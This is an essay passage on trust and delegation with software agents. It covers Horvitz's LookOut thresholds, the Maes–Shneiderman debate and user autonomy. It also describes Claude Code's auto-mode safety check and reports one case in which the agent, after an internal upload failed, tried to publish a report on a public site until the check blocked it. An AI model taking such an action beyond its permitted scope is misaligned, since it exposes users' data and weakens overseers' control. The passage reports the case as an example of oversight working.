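Milewski and Lewis borrowed a three-stage theory of how trust develops from research on close relationships. John Rempel and colleagues proposed it in 1985, and Muir applied it to machines. A person first finds a partner's behaviour predictable, then comes to see the partner as dependable, and finally has faith that the partner will behave well in situations they have never faced together.

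The theory fits gradual learning well. The research head would first notice that her assistant always files one mailing list correctly, then come to see it as a reliable filer, and eventually let it handle new kinds of message.

The experiments do not support the idea that trust grows from predictability to dependability to faith. Muir and Moray had expected this order, but according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, their results suggested the opposite, with faith the best predictor of trust at the beginning. Jieun Lee then repeated their pasteurisation experiment with 12 male students and later with engineering students. She also tested drivers in a simulated, partly automated car. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. After this failure to reproduce the original result, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) called for further replications in *Does automation trust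 evolve from a leap of faith?*

The groups were too small and the results too inconsistent to justify designing an agent around a fixed sequence of stages. But if some people do begin with faith, they trust the machine before they have evidence about it, and a gradual introduction would have to correct their trust as well as build it.

Faith is also the part of trust that a record supports least, since it concerns situations the record does not contain.

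### What fifty successes prove

Suppose the assistant has made 50 decisions and the research head has found no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 50 successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. At a failure rate of 5.8 per cent, this chance is about 5 per cent. The 50 successes are therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any failure rate up to about 6 per cent.

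In general, the upper limit after n successes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large:

| Successes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 50 successes are enough depends on how bad a failure is. In the earlier scheduling example, a request took 5 minutes by hand and 1 minute to explain, and a failure wasted 20 minutes. The research head therefore saves time by delegating without checking if the failure rate, p, is below 20 per cent (1 + 20p < 5). Fourteen successes in a row rule out a higher rate at 95 per cent confidence. Maes's argument therefore works well for ordinary requests, and a few weeks of watching the assistant can justify relying on it.

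Now suppose a mistake would lose her 10,000 minutes, about a month's work, because it would damage the group's relationship with its funder. Delegation still saves 4 minutes each time, so the highest tolerable failure rate is 4/10,000, or 0.04 per cent. She would need about 7,500 successes to rule out a higher rate, which would take more than fourteen years at ten such requests a week.

The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. But a learning agent replaces its old examples, and the supplier of a newer agent may replace its language model. An agent's successes from before such a change are still some evidence of its reliability, but the formula provides no way to weigh them.

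### A long good record and a rare exception

Above all, the calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. The research head's rule for building notices had handled about 200 messages correctly before it hid the warning about the power cut. By the formula, its failure rate was probably below 1.5 per cent, but none of those 200 messages had tested what the rule would do with a warning.

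A rare exception can cause the same trouble even if nothing changes. Suppose one invitation in 200 contains an unusual condition, such as the note that committed the research head to chair the budget committee. If the assistant mishandles all of these invitations and no others, it is right 99.5 per cent of the time and has a 78 per cent chance (0.995⁵⁰) of making no mistakes in its first 50 decisions.

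If the user trusts the agent to be right 99.5 per cent of the time, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average but far too high for the one invitation that matters. She could try to keep a separate record for unusual invitations, but with no examples of them, any failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent is possible. She would also have to read each invitation to recognise the unusual ones.

Maes could reply that human assistants have the same problem, since nobody has a record of how a new secretary handles a once-in-a-decade request. But a manager has other evidence. If the secretary asks a sensible question about an odd invitation in her second week, she has shown some judgement that may carry over to other unusual requests. The 1993 calendar agent could not give such evidence, because it never read the note. An agent built on a language model can read it, so its user has more reason to hope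 that it will notice the condition. But she still learns very little about whether it will from seeing it handle fifty ordinary invitations.

She would learn more by writing ten invitations with different catches in them and seeing whether the assistant noticed. Even if it noticed all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and the test would cover only the kinds of catch she had thought of. A supplier could run a larger test by collecting unusual cases from thousands of users, but the results would apply only to agents that still behaved like the version it had tested.

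Kozierok and Maes suggested a different kind of protection, in which the user could let the agent act alone only if its confidence was high and the meeting was at least a certain time away. If the assistant wrongly accepts a meeting three weeks from now, the research head has time to read its report and withdraw. This protects her even against exceptions that neither she nor the assistant foresaw, as long as she reads the report and the mistake can still be corrected.

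## When an agent should act, ask or stay silent

Kozierok and Maes's condition about the date of the meeting reflects how serious a mistake would be, which the agent's confidence does not measure. The research head's assistant can file a newsletter if it is 95 per cent sure where the newsletter belongs, but it should probably ask her before turning down a visitor, even if it is 95 per cent sure that she would do so.

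### LookOut and its three choices

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built this idea into LookOut, a scheduling assistant inside the mail and calendar program Outlook. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for combining agents with direct manipulation. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz thought existing agents guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at bad moments, and took too little account of whether acting was worth the trouble.

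When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples which words go with which category. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It interpreted relative dates from the day the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today.

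LookOut asked the user whether she wanted help when it estimated a moderate probability that she did, and it did nothing when the probability was low. She could also start it herself by clicking an icon. If she ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Even when LookOut acted without asking, it produced only a draft appointment. When it could not work out the day and time, it showed the user the relevant week and let her choose. Horvitz called this a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. The research head's assistant could treat a doubtful invitation similarly, by marking the meeting as tentative in her calendar without replying to the organiser.

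Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they called up the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, though the time levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this pattern to set how long it waited before offering help, since an offer is more distracting while the user is still reading than a few seconds later.

### Where the thresholds come from

LookOut chose between acting, asking and staying silent by comparing their expected utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and an expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Each choice has one utility if she wants it and another if she doesn't:

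expected utility = p × (utility if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility if she doesn't)

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to accept an invitation. Accepting rightly gains 1 and accepting wrongly loses 9. Staying silent counts as 0, because the research head then deals with the invitation herself. If asking is impossible, the assistant should accept when

p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 0.9.

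Now suppose it can ask, that a question costs her 0.2 in time and distraction, and that her answer settles the matter. If she wants to accept, the assistant accepts and the result is 1 − 0.2. If she doesn't, the result is −0.2. The expected utility of asking is therefore p − 0.2, which is better than silence when p is above 0.2. Accepting without asking is better still when

p − 9(1 − p) > p − 0.2

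which simplifies to 9(1 − p) < 0.2, or p above about 0.98. The assistant should stay silent below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.98, and act above that.

Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.9 to 0.98. At a probability of 0.95, acting has an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than doing nothing, but asking has an expected utility of 0.75.

If a wrong acceptance loses only 1, the last condition becomes 1 − p < 0.2, and the assistant should act when p is above 0.8. In general, it should ask when p is between a/g and 1 − a/l, where g is the gain, l is the loss and a is the penalty for each question. If a/g is larger than 1 − a/l, it should never ask, and should act whenever p is above l/(g + l). In the table, g is always 1 and a is always 0.2.

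| Loss from a wrong action | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 |
| 9 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 1 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.09 | Never | Above 0.09 |

The bottom row might describe filing a newsletter, where the user will soon notice a mistake and can drag it back. Asking would bother the user more than a mistake would, so the assistant should file the newsletter even on a weak guess.

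The threshold for acting also changes with circumstances. Horvitz gives the example of a user deep in another task. An unwanted action disrupts her more, so the threshold should rise. If she is in a hurry and would welcome the help, the agent's silence harms her more and the threshold should fall.

### What the calculation takes for granted

All this depends on p being accurate. LookOut's first training set had equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, but perhaps only one in ten of a user's real messages concerns her calendar. A classifier that did not correct for this difference would assign a probability of 0.9 to messages when only half of them were relevant. At a loss of 9, acting on those messages would do far more harm than good. LookOut could reduce such errors because it continued to learn from the user's own mail.

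Maes and Kozierok's confidence number is a worse substitute for p, because it is not a probability of being right. Kozierok and Maes also planned a graph of past predictions, which would work better if it covered enough cases.

The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly. Suppose that when the research head does not want to accept, she still says yes one time in ten because she is busy. The expected utility of asking falls to p − 0.2 − 0.9(1 − p), so asking is better than silence only when p is above 0.58. The upper threshold hardly changes. Occasional careless answers therefore remove much of the reason to ask about unlikely actions, and people become careless when they are asked very often.

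Finally, somebody has to know how much harm a mistake would do. The assistant that missed the note about the budget committee would have used the loss for an ordinary planning meeting and accepted the invitation. Setting a much larger loss for all invitations would protect the user, but the assistant would then have to ask about nearly all of them.

### Thresholds that the user sets

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly, much as they did with the Media Laboratory's agents. Horvitz pointed out that thresholds chosen directly still imply some set of utilities.

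The research head's earlier thresholds for accepting invitations were 0.4 and 0.8. If the agent's confidence were an accurate probability, the lower threshold would imply that the bother of answering a question is 0.4 times the benefit of a correct acceptance. The upper one would imply that a wrong acceptance does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, because 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. If she thinks it does nine times as much, she should raise the upper threshold to about 0.96. Few people could say offhand how many correct acceptances make up for a wrong one, which is a reason to let them set thresholds instead, although they still make that judgement implicitly when they do.

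LookOut offered a safer way to find suitable settings. In manual mode it acted only when the user clicked, but she could set it to show a red tick on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. Holding the cursor over the icon showed a summary of what it would have done. Before letting it act on its own, she could use it this way for a month and count how often she agreed with it.

Schiaffino and Amandi (2005), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, objected to both approaches. They complained that thresholds stay fixed when the user's behaviour changes, and that agents apply the same ones to every action and situation. The second complaint is not quite fair to Maes and Kozierok, who let users set thresholds for each type of action, though an invitation from the funder and one from a salesman would still be subject to the same pair of thresholds. They also thought that utilities,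 whether they came from defaults, experts or users, did not take account of how a person wants to be helped in a particular context.

Their own agent learned this from the user's reactions. If it warned her that two meetings overlapped and she then asked for another date, it recorded the warning as a failure. After enough similar cases, it suggested a date straight away. They tried it with 30 users of a calendar program, half of whom had an agent without the new method. The learning agent chose the right kind of help more often, and its choices tended to improve over the sessions.

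### Questions that teach the agent

Fleming and Cohen thought a near tie between options gave an agent another reason to ask the user. In their hockey example, the two folders scored 2.272 and 2.201, a difference of about 3 per cent, and the MIT mail agent would probably have done nothing. They suggested treating a choice as clear only if the best score beat the next by a fixed margin, such as 10 per cent.

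If the choice is unclear and other users' agents can't help, the agent computes a "clarification factor" based on how close the scores are, how important the possible actions are, and how often it has bothered the user recently. The agent interrupts only if the factor is above a "bother threshold" that the user has set. Otherwise it puts the question in a box in the corner of the screen, which shows how many questions are waiting. The user can open the box at any time.

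The question box adds a useful fourth choice to Horvitz's three, because a question left there disturbs the user much less than an interruption. It suits filing better than invitations, because an organiser who needs an answer by noon cannot wait until the research head opens the box.

Once the user has chosen the Hockey folder, the agent proposes two rules, one for messages about the hockey pool from David Fleming and one for messages about the pool from anyone. She can accept or edit either, or reject both. A single answer can therefore settle many later cases. If a question carries a penalty of 0.2 and its answer covers ten messages, the penalty is 0.02 per message. The threshold calculation treats each message separately, so it undervalues questions whose answers cover many messages.

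But a near tie between actions is a poor sign that a mistake would do harm. The assistant that accepted the planning meeting had no close alternative to accepting, so Fleming and Cohen's agent would not have asked about it either. Their method finds cases where the agent's examples point to different actions, whereas Horvitz's can also find cases where a small doubt matters because a mistake would cause a large loss. An agent could use both tests.

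### People who would rather not be asked

People differ in how willing they are to be interrupted by an agent. *Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) reports a survey of 42 people about how they wanted agents to behave. Ten per cent did not mind interruptions, 14 per cent would not tolerate them, and 76 per cent accepted them only if the matter was important and relevant to them. The sample was small and included members of the researchers' own group, so the percentages are rough, but the respondents clearly disagreed.

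In the example with a loss of 9, if a user puts the loss from being asked a question at 0.02, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.998. If a user puts it above 0.9, the agent should never ask, but should accept when p is above 0.9 and otherwise stay silent. The same program with the same information should therefore behave quite differently for these two users.

The majority's answer is the hardest to use, because the agent has to identify what is important before it can decide whether to interrupt. Forty per cent of the participants could not name situations where they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. Schiaffino and Amandi put this down to inexperience with agents, and concluded that the agent would have to discover such preferences itself.

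They extended their learning method to choose between interrupting the user and leaving her a notification, and between a warning, a suggestion and an action. On calendar problems built from interviews with 12 of the participants, the new method was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method based on confidence. A decision counted as right if it matched what people had said they wanted, which may differ from what they would want when busy.

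Microsoft's Office Assistant is the hard case. Its best-known character, an animated paperclip called Clippit, offered help while people worked in programs such as Word. Its mistakes were very easy to reverse, since users could dismiss an unwanted offer without losing any work. Yet Schiaffino and Amandi report that Microsoft's product managers decided to "kill" Clippit because of widespread scorn from developers.

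The threshold for asking helps to explain how offers that seem harmless can hurt the user. Suppose an offer of help saves her 60 seconds if she wants it, and takes 6 seconds of her attention either way. The offer is worth making only if she wants it more than one time in ten. If she wants it one time in twenty, then twenty offers save her one minute but take two minutes of her attention. Closing the window doesn't give her back the time or her train of thought. The offer also becomes less worthwhile as she learns the program, because it then saves her less time.

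Developers' scorn does not measure lost time, and some of it may have been for the cartoon. Norman (1997), a cognitive scientist, had thought the main difficulties with agents would be social. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, he warned that giving an agent a human form leads people to expect human understanding, and he advised designers to offer an alternative to users who did not want a humanlike agent. LookOut let users choose between ordinary windows and an animated character that spoke to them and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away".

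### Permission, records and undo

Norman wanted users to be sure that an agent would take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission and would keep private matters private. He also wanted them to be sure they could always trace the sequence of its actions and undo any that were unwarranted. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

Being able to undo an action lowers the threshold for acting because it reduces the loss from a mistake, but only if the user checks the assistant's work and notices the mistake in time. Suppose the loss from a wrong acceptance is 9 if the research head misses it, but only 0.5 if she catches it and withdraws. If she catches 90 per cent of them, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.35, and the assistant should act without asking when its confidence is above 0.85. If she catches only half, the average loss is 4.75 and the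 threshold rises to 0.96.

Norman expected people to want a full report of an agent's actions at first, and to find such reports annoying once they trusted the agent. He thought they would still want to be able to see one, just as many people like to look over their bank statements although they seldom find an error. The agent should therefore keep a full record of its actions even if the user chooses to receive fewer reports.

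Undo also has to work when she needs it. *Alas I am Undone* describes a word processor in which a user who accidentally deleted some text and then switched to outline view could no longer undo the deletion. Switching to page view caused no such problem. The article questions whether undo that works 99 per cent of the time is better than undo that often fails. People who come to rely on it will take less care, so the rare failure may do more damage.

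An agent's mistakes are also hard to undo because other things happen before the user discovers them. If the assistant misfiled a message on Tuesday and the research head finds out on Friday, she wants to reverse that one action and keep everything done since. *Reflections on Undo* calls this selective undo and notes that it is particularly important when several people work on the same object, because somebody else may have changed it since the mistake. The same applies to a mailbox that a user shares with her agent.

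*Reflections on Undo* also draws on Abowd and Dix's distinction between what undo does in the system and what the user wants from it. Withdrawing an acceptance might only involve deleting a calendar entry and sending a message. But the research head wants things to be as they were before, and they won't be if the organiser has already booked a room and turned somebody else away.

### Kay's forecast and the agents of 2026

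Kay predicted that agents would spread fastest where mistakes are easy to undo. According to Parry, he also expected slow progress where undoing them is hard or impossible. Parry thinks the prediction has held up remarkably well, since code-completion programs spread fast while autonomous decisions in health care and finance remain restricted.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

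Kay predicted this pattern. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can test a change before anyone uses it, so most mistakes are easy to catch or undo. That may be why agents spread first in programming, but the figures don't establish it, because software engineers were also the first to build such agents and built them for their own work. The sample also overrepresents jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. The figures come from one company, and Claude itself classified the actions. Parry says that the pattern "isn't about technical capability", but the figures don't rule out that agents were simply better at programming.

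Even if few actions are irreversible, many jobs may include at least one. If a job takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs will include one. In practice such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that share. But even one can matter more to the user than the rest of the job. When an agent compares forty flights and buys one, the purchase is the only action that is hard to undo and the one the user cares about.

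Some agents already work with little supervision on tasks that are hard to undo. Anthropic's examples of highly autonomous work included sending meeting reminders, which can't be unsent but do little harm, and trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If they were, they are an exception to Kay's forecast, since a trader cannot take back a bad trade.

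Reversibility has a clearer influence on what agents may do without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change, begun in August 2026, to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second program checks each action, lets routine ones go ahead, and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

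The check considers the circumstances as well as the type of command. Before a command that could discard recent changes, it looks for unsaved work. It also distinguishes between sending code to a team's private repository and sending it to a public one. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do, because a document can't be reliably taken back once strangers may have copied it.

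This is close to what the threshold calculation recommends, which is that the agent act freely where mistakes do little harm and ask where they could do more. Anthropic departs from it by naming some actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The calculation treats a very large possible loss as a reason to ask, but if people sometimes approve without thinking, such a loss can make even asking too risky.

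The arrangement depends on the checking program recognising which actions are dangerous. In Anthropic's test, it stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that this was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but pointed out that the other 11 per cent would have gone through. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, so the same kind of check will now apply to actions outside programming, where there may be no earlier version to restore.

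## The dispute over user control and responsibility

A user who lets an agent act without asking is still accountable for what it does, as a manager is for her staff, but it is less clear that she is still in control. Designers argued about this throughout the 1990s, partly because they used "control" to mean three different things: feeling in control, being able to predict what the software will do, and being able to stop or change it.

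### Feeling, predicting and stopping

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman wrote mainly about the feeling of control. He argued that people are comfortable with a machine only if they feel in control of it, and that this feeling comes partly from understanding the machine and partly from confidence in it. He expected confidence to grow slowly, as it did with the automatic choke and the automatic transmission, which drivers took decades to accept. He also thought people were right to be wary, because engineers had a poor record with large, complex systems. He therefore wanted a technical guarantee that agents were under control, as well as reassurance for the user that all was going to plan.

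A designer can make users feel in control without ensuring that they are. *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), a workshop report, describes how people installed software on the Macintosh. The user started an installer, which put new files where they were needed and sometimes moved or deleted old ones. She had good reason to feel in control, because the computer had carried out her command. But she did not know which files had gone where, and if the new program caused trouble, she would find it extremely difficult to remove completely.

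Airline pilots can disengage the automatic systems, but Norman reported that they were uncomfortable with so much automation and felt "out of the loop".

Predicting what an agent will do is also different from controlling it. The research head may know that her assistant will misfile every message from one mailing list but have no setting to prevent it. Or she may be able to switch the assistant off at any time without knowing what it will do if she leaves it on.

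### Shneiderman's case for direct command

Shneiderman and Maes held their two debates in January and March 1997. Shneiderman did not lay out his case as a formal argument, but it can be put in four steps:

1. People can be responsible for what a computer does only if they control it.
2. They control it only if they can see what it is doing and predict what it will do.
3. Programs that adapt to the user, or that pose as people, are harder to understand and predict.
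4. Users should therefore keep direct command, and software should amplify their own actions.

He did not always say which kind of control he meant. After demonstrating his displays, he said that they give users "the feeling of being in control and therefore they can be responsible". Feeling in control is not enough to make a user responsible. The Macintosh user felt in control of the installer, but it would be unfair to blame her for files she could not trace.

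Maes thought people could give up control over details and still have the control they needed. Her example was taking her car to a mechanic. She says what she wants fixed but doesn't know how the mechanic will do it, and she doesn't mind as long as the job is done reasonably well and saves her time.

Kasbah, a marketplace built by her group, shows how this could work in software. Its agents bought and sold second-hand books and music for their owners. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, take up to two months, and keep the price high until near the end. The student could not predict who would buy the album or when, but the agent could not sell it for less than $9, so a bad bargain would bring in at most $3 less than the asking price. The limit works because a seller cares about little besides the price. The research head has no similar limit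 to set for an invitation from the group's main funder.

She also repeated her argument that someone with too much work needs "extra eyes or extra ears", however good the interface is.

Shneiderman thought people could take in much more visual information than designers gave them. Screens of the time showed about 40 icons, and he wanted to show 4,000 items or more. His best example was a display of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, which plotted their ages against the number of days before a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and the display showed that many cases had taken far longer. It also showed strange lines of points, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found young people from one county who had been arrested in drug raids on the same day and put on treatment plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anybody could program an agent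 to anticipate patterns like that.

This is a good reason to let people look at their data, if they have time. Maes replied that Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised information, while hers might spend a couple of hours a week on the Web. An official studying one database can spend an afternoon on some odd lines, but the research head, with 30 messages to answer before a meeting, would be glad if somebody else noticed them.

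Shneiderman drew on research into cockpits and nuclear control rooms when discussing predictability. Operators tend to disengage an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even in an emergency where it might have helped. He thought people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed.

Maes answered that she worked on a different kind of problem, in which an agent's mistakes do no great harm, such as recommending Web pages. She chose such problems deliberately because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. For recommendations, some unpredictability is even an advantage. Her company's program Firefly suggested films people had not thought to ask for, and it would have been useless if they could have predicted all its suggestions.

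But her reply does not refute Shneiderman's point for tasks where mistakes do serious harm. Some of the Media Laboratory's agents handled tasks close to this kind, such as the calendar agent, which could decline a meeting in its user's name.

Shneiderman's conclusion was also milder than the four steps suggest. When an audience member asked how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation could allow, he said he favoured more automation as long as it preserved the user's sense of control and responsibility, though he admitted that he was not quite answering the question. He most wanted to see a project on graphical macros, which let a user record a series of steps on the screen and replay them. A macro can save as much work as an agent, but the user has already chosen every step it carries out.

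### Half a point of agreement

Both debaters claimed Firefly as a success for their side. Shneiderman had searched its Web site for agents and found none, although the company had once been called Agents, Inc. He considered the site a lovely direct-manipulation interface, where users made their choices by clicking. Maes replied that Firefly did have an agent, which tracked users' preferences and made recommendations but had no on-screen character.

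Shneiderman was willing to "concede half a point". He now saw two levels in a program. Users wanted a predictable, controllable interface, but the level below it could use clever, adaptive methods such as collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked. He compared this to saving a file. The computer makes complicated decisions about where on the disk to put the data, but the user always gets the same file back. A car engine similarly adjusts itself to the temperature while the driver just turns the key and steps on the gas.

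The comparison works only when the adaptation doesn't change what the user gets. She doesn't care which part of the disk holds her file, but an assistant that adapts its filing to her habits affects which folder holds an urgent message. That matters to her, and it happens in the part of the program that Shneiderman wanted to keep predictable. Collaborative filtering has the same problem, because two users who click the same button see different films.

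Maes suggested a better way of combining the two styles. An agent could watch which films a user seemed to like and highlight promising areas of Shneiderman's FilmFinder. The sliders would work as before, and all the other films would remain on the screen, so the user, unlike the reader of Kay's breakfast newspaper, could see what the agent had passed over. Maes thought people would sometimes want even less control and would rather be "couch-potatoes" who waited for a suggestion.

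By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman both accepted that users must be able to understand and control any agent, and Maes added that users must be able to bypass it. They still disagreed about comparing agents to human helpers. Maes's arguments relied on comparisons with mechanics, travel agents, students and personal assistants, while Shneiderman did not think dealings between people were a good model for interfaces. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision of agents among its topics.

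Shneiderman begged the audience to stop arguing about which systems were friendlier and to test real users on real tasks. Neither debater presented an experiment that compared the two styles. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Chasins, 2026) describes one in which eighteen people edited programs by direct manipulation, by natural-language requests, and with both available. When they had both, they made only 6.14 per cent of their edits through language. Direct manipulation helped them break tasks down and work in small steps, and it eased some of the known difficulties of understanding model-written code.

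The result supports Shneiderman's view of what people like to do when they are working closely on something. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because one request could do the work of many manual edits. About six of every 100 edits were requests in language. If each had done the work of 16 manual edits, those six would have accomplished about as much as the other 94. The participants were also giving the program their attention, whereas Maes proposed agents partly for work that people have no time to attend to.

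### Who answers for a blurred photograph

During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Alan Wexelblat was using to photograph the event, was a sort of agent. Shneiderman later found that almost all of the slides were unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the picture. Wexelblat did not know this and had simply pointed it at the stage, so it had focused on a poster in the background.

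Shneiderman divided the responsibility among three parties. He took some himself because he had not given Wexelblat proper instructions. Wexelblat might take some as the direct user, and the manufacturer some for a design that gave too little feedback. Shneiderman assigned none to the camera, consistent with his complaint that newspaper articles held the computer responsible when the cause of a failure was always a programmer or an operator.

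The story is awkward for his argument against agents, however. The camera did not adapt to Wexelblat or pretend to be a person, and anyone who knew about the focusing area could have predicted what the camera would do. Wexelblat chose the moment, aimed the camera and pressed the button, so he presumably felt in control. He could have moved the focus to the speakers. He just didn't know about the focusing area, and users can lack that kind of information about even a very simple device.

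Dividing the blame also doesn't settle who has to put things right. Suppose a magazine had paid Shneiderman for the photographs. He would have owed it usable pictures or a refund, even if the manufacturer was entirely at fault. He could then have complained to the manufacturer, but the magazine would not have had to.

The research head likewise owes an apology to any visitor her assistant wrongly turns down, because the refusal went out in her name. How much she is to blame, though, depends on what she could have known and prevented. She is hardly to blame if the supplier hid a rule that declined all invitations from outside the university, but much more to blame if she let the assistant answer strangers after watching it handle only newsletters. Shneiderman was therefore right that blame requires some control, but a person may still have to answer to others for something she did not control.

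Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, since they delegated the task to software that runs on their behalf. She did not see why this was a problem for agents in particular rather than for software in general. A learning agent complicates this, though. If the assistant wrongly accepts a meeting because the research head once hurried through five similar suggestions, the research head unknowingly helped to cause the mistake. The designer also contributed by making the program count a hurried click as a considered decision.

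### Lanier on people who adapt to their agents

Lanier thought the debate over better and worse agents missed the main danger. "Agents make people redefine themselves into lesser beings," he wrote. In his account, a person first defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart. She begins to think of it as like a person, and then of herself as like a computer. Without noticing, she limits herself to the categories the computer can handle. An agent makes this worse because it contains a model of her, and she starts to behave in ways that fit the model.

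His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He told readers to watch its owners contort themselves to take down simple notes and give undue importance to tasks that fit a database, such as "Call Mom!" In *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier added that many people already arrange their lives to look good in the crude databases used to calculate credit ratings. He asked readers to imagine the same influence on their choice of books, surgeons and blind dates.

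Maes agreed in part with the charge that agents make people dumb, which she associated with Lanier. She argued that someone who never repairs her car will not learn about cars, but that this is no problem as long as she can call a mechanic, and she can learn about something else instead. This answers a worry about lost skills, but Lanier feared that someone who lets an agent choose her music would come to want the music it could choose, whereas calling a mechanic does not change what the owner wants from a car.

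He gave very little evidence. His weakest step is from treating a computer as a person to treating oneself as a computer, which he justified only by calling it "unavoidable psychological algebra". But a designer could test the milder claim that people make themselves easier to predict.

Suppose the research head's assistant predicted 70 per cent of her decisions correctly in January and 90 per cent in June. The designer could keep a copy of the January version and run it on her June decisions. If the old copy still gets 70 per cent right, the improvement came from learning. If it gets 85 per cent right, most of the improvement came from her decisions becoming easier to predict, perhaps because her mail or her own behaviour had changed. Lanier made a similar objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a human being. He argued that a machine might pass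 because it had got smarter or because the judge had got stupider, and that the test gives no way to know which.

Some adaptation is harmless. If the research head starts writing clearer subject lines so that the assistant can sort her messages, her colleagues benefit too. But she should worry if she has stopped going to the kinds of meeting it handles badly.

Lanier also expected other people to manipulate agents. Advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies" that learned how agents worked and designed material to attract them, while ordinary people without this knowledge would become invisible. A user who could predict her agent and switch it off whenever she liked might still not realise that an advertiser was choosing what she saw. According to MIT Media Lab, Maes made a related complaint in January 2025, saying that AI agents were still easily tricked.

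### Whose goals the software serves

In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum noted that researchers judged agents by competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. They proposed adding the user's autonomy, which Friedman defines as the capability to act on one's own decisions and to be guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals.

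A user can have autonomy in this sense without controlling each step. The research head may have more of it if an assistant files her mail and leaves her free for research, provided it files the way she would want. This supports most of what Maes needed the example of the mechanic to show. It also lets Shneiderman object more precisely that a program can do good work and still leave its user unable to tell whether it is serving her goals.

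Friedman's report adapts the framework from the earlier work with Nissenbaum and lists four ways a system can weaken users' autonomy. It may lack a capability the user needs. For example, one company designed a video-conferencing workstation with no simple switch to turn off the microphone, so users could not easily get a moment's privacy. A system may have the capability but make it too complicated to use. It may hide how it works, or its supplier may misrepresent what it can do.

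Friedman's example of hidden workings was a mail or news filter that users train. Users see the results, which may be very good, but not why the filter deleted one message or overlooked one story. Friedman gave researchers some credit for agents that explained an action by pointing to a similar situation. But these explanations did not show users the rule behind the action, so users could not easily judge whether the agent was following their principles.

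That is a fair criticism of the Media Laboratory's explanations, though its agents had no general rules to show. A designer could display the agents' stored examples, weights and formula, but these would be too complex for most users to follow. The research head would probably learn more from a sentence such as "I ignore notes attached to invitations", which would have warned her about the budget committee.

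It is sometimes better to limit the user's freedom. Mark Rosenstein, one of the workshop's participants, had worked on software to teach US Navy students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would start the plant, and students who explored them understood it well. The Navy wanted everyone to learn one procedure and told the developers, "There will be no free-form light-offs." This made sense because crews changed often, a standard procedure helped them communicate, and people under stress were more likely to complete steps they knew by heart. But the students also needed some understanding of the alternatives in case something broke.

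Friedman accepted that designers may restrict users for safety, including well-meaning users with poor judgement. An assistant that refuses to send passwords to strangers restricts its user in this way, though the user might well approve on reflection. The framework includes no method for weighing such limits against one another or for measuring autonomy, so two designers could apply it and build quite different assistants.

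### Faces, voices and false expectations

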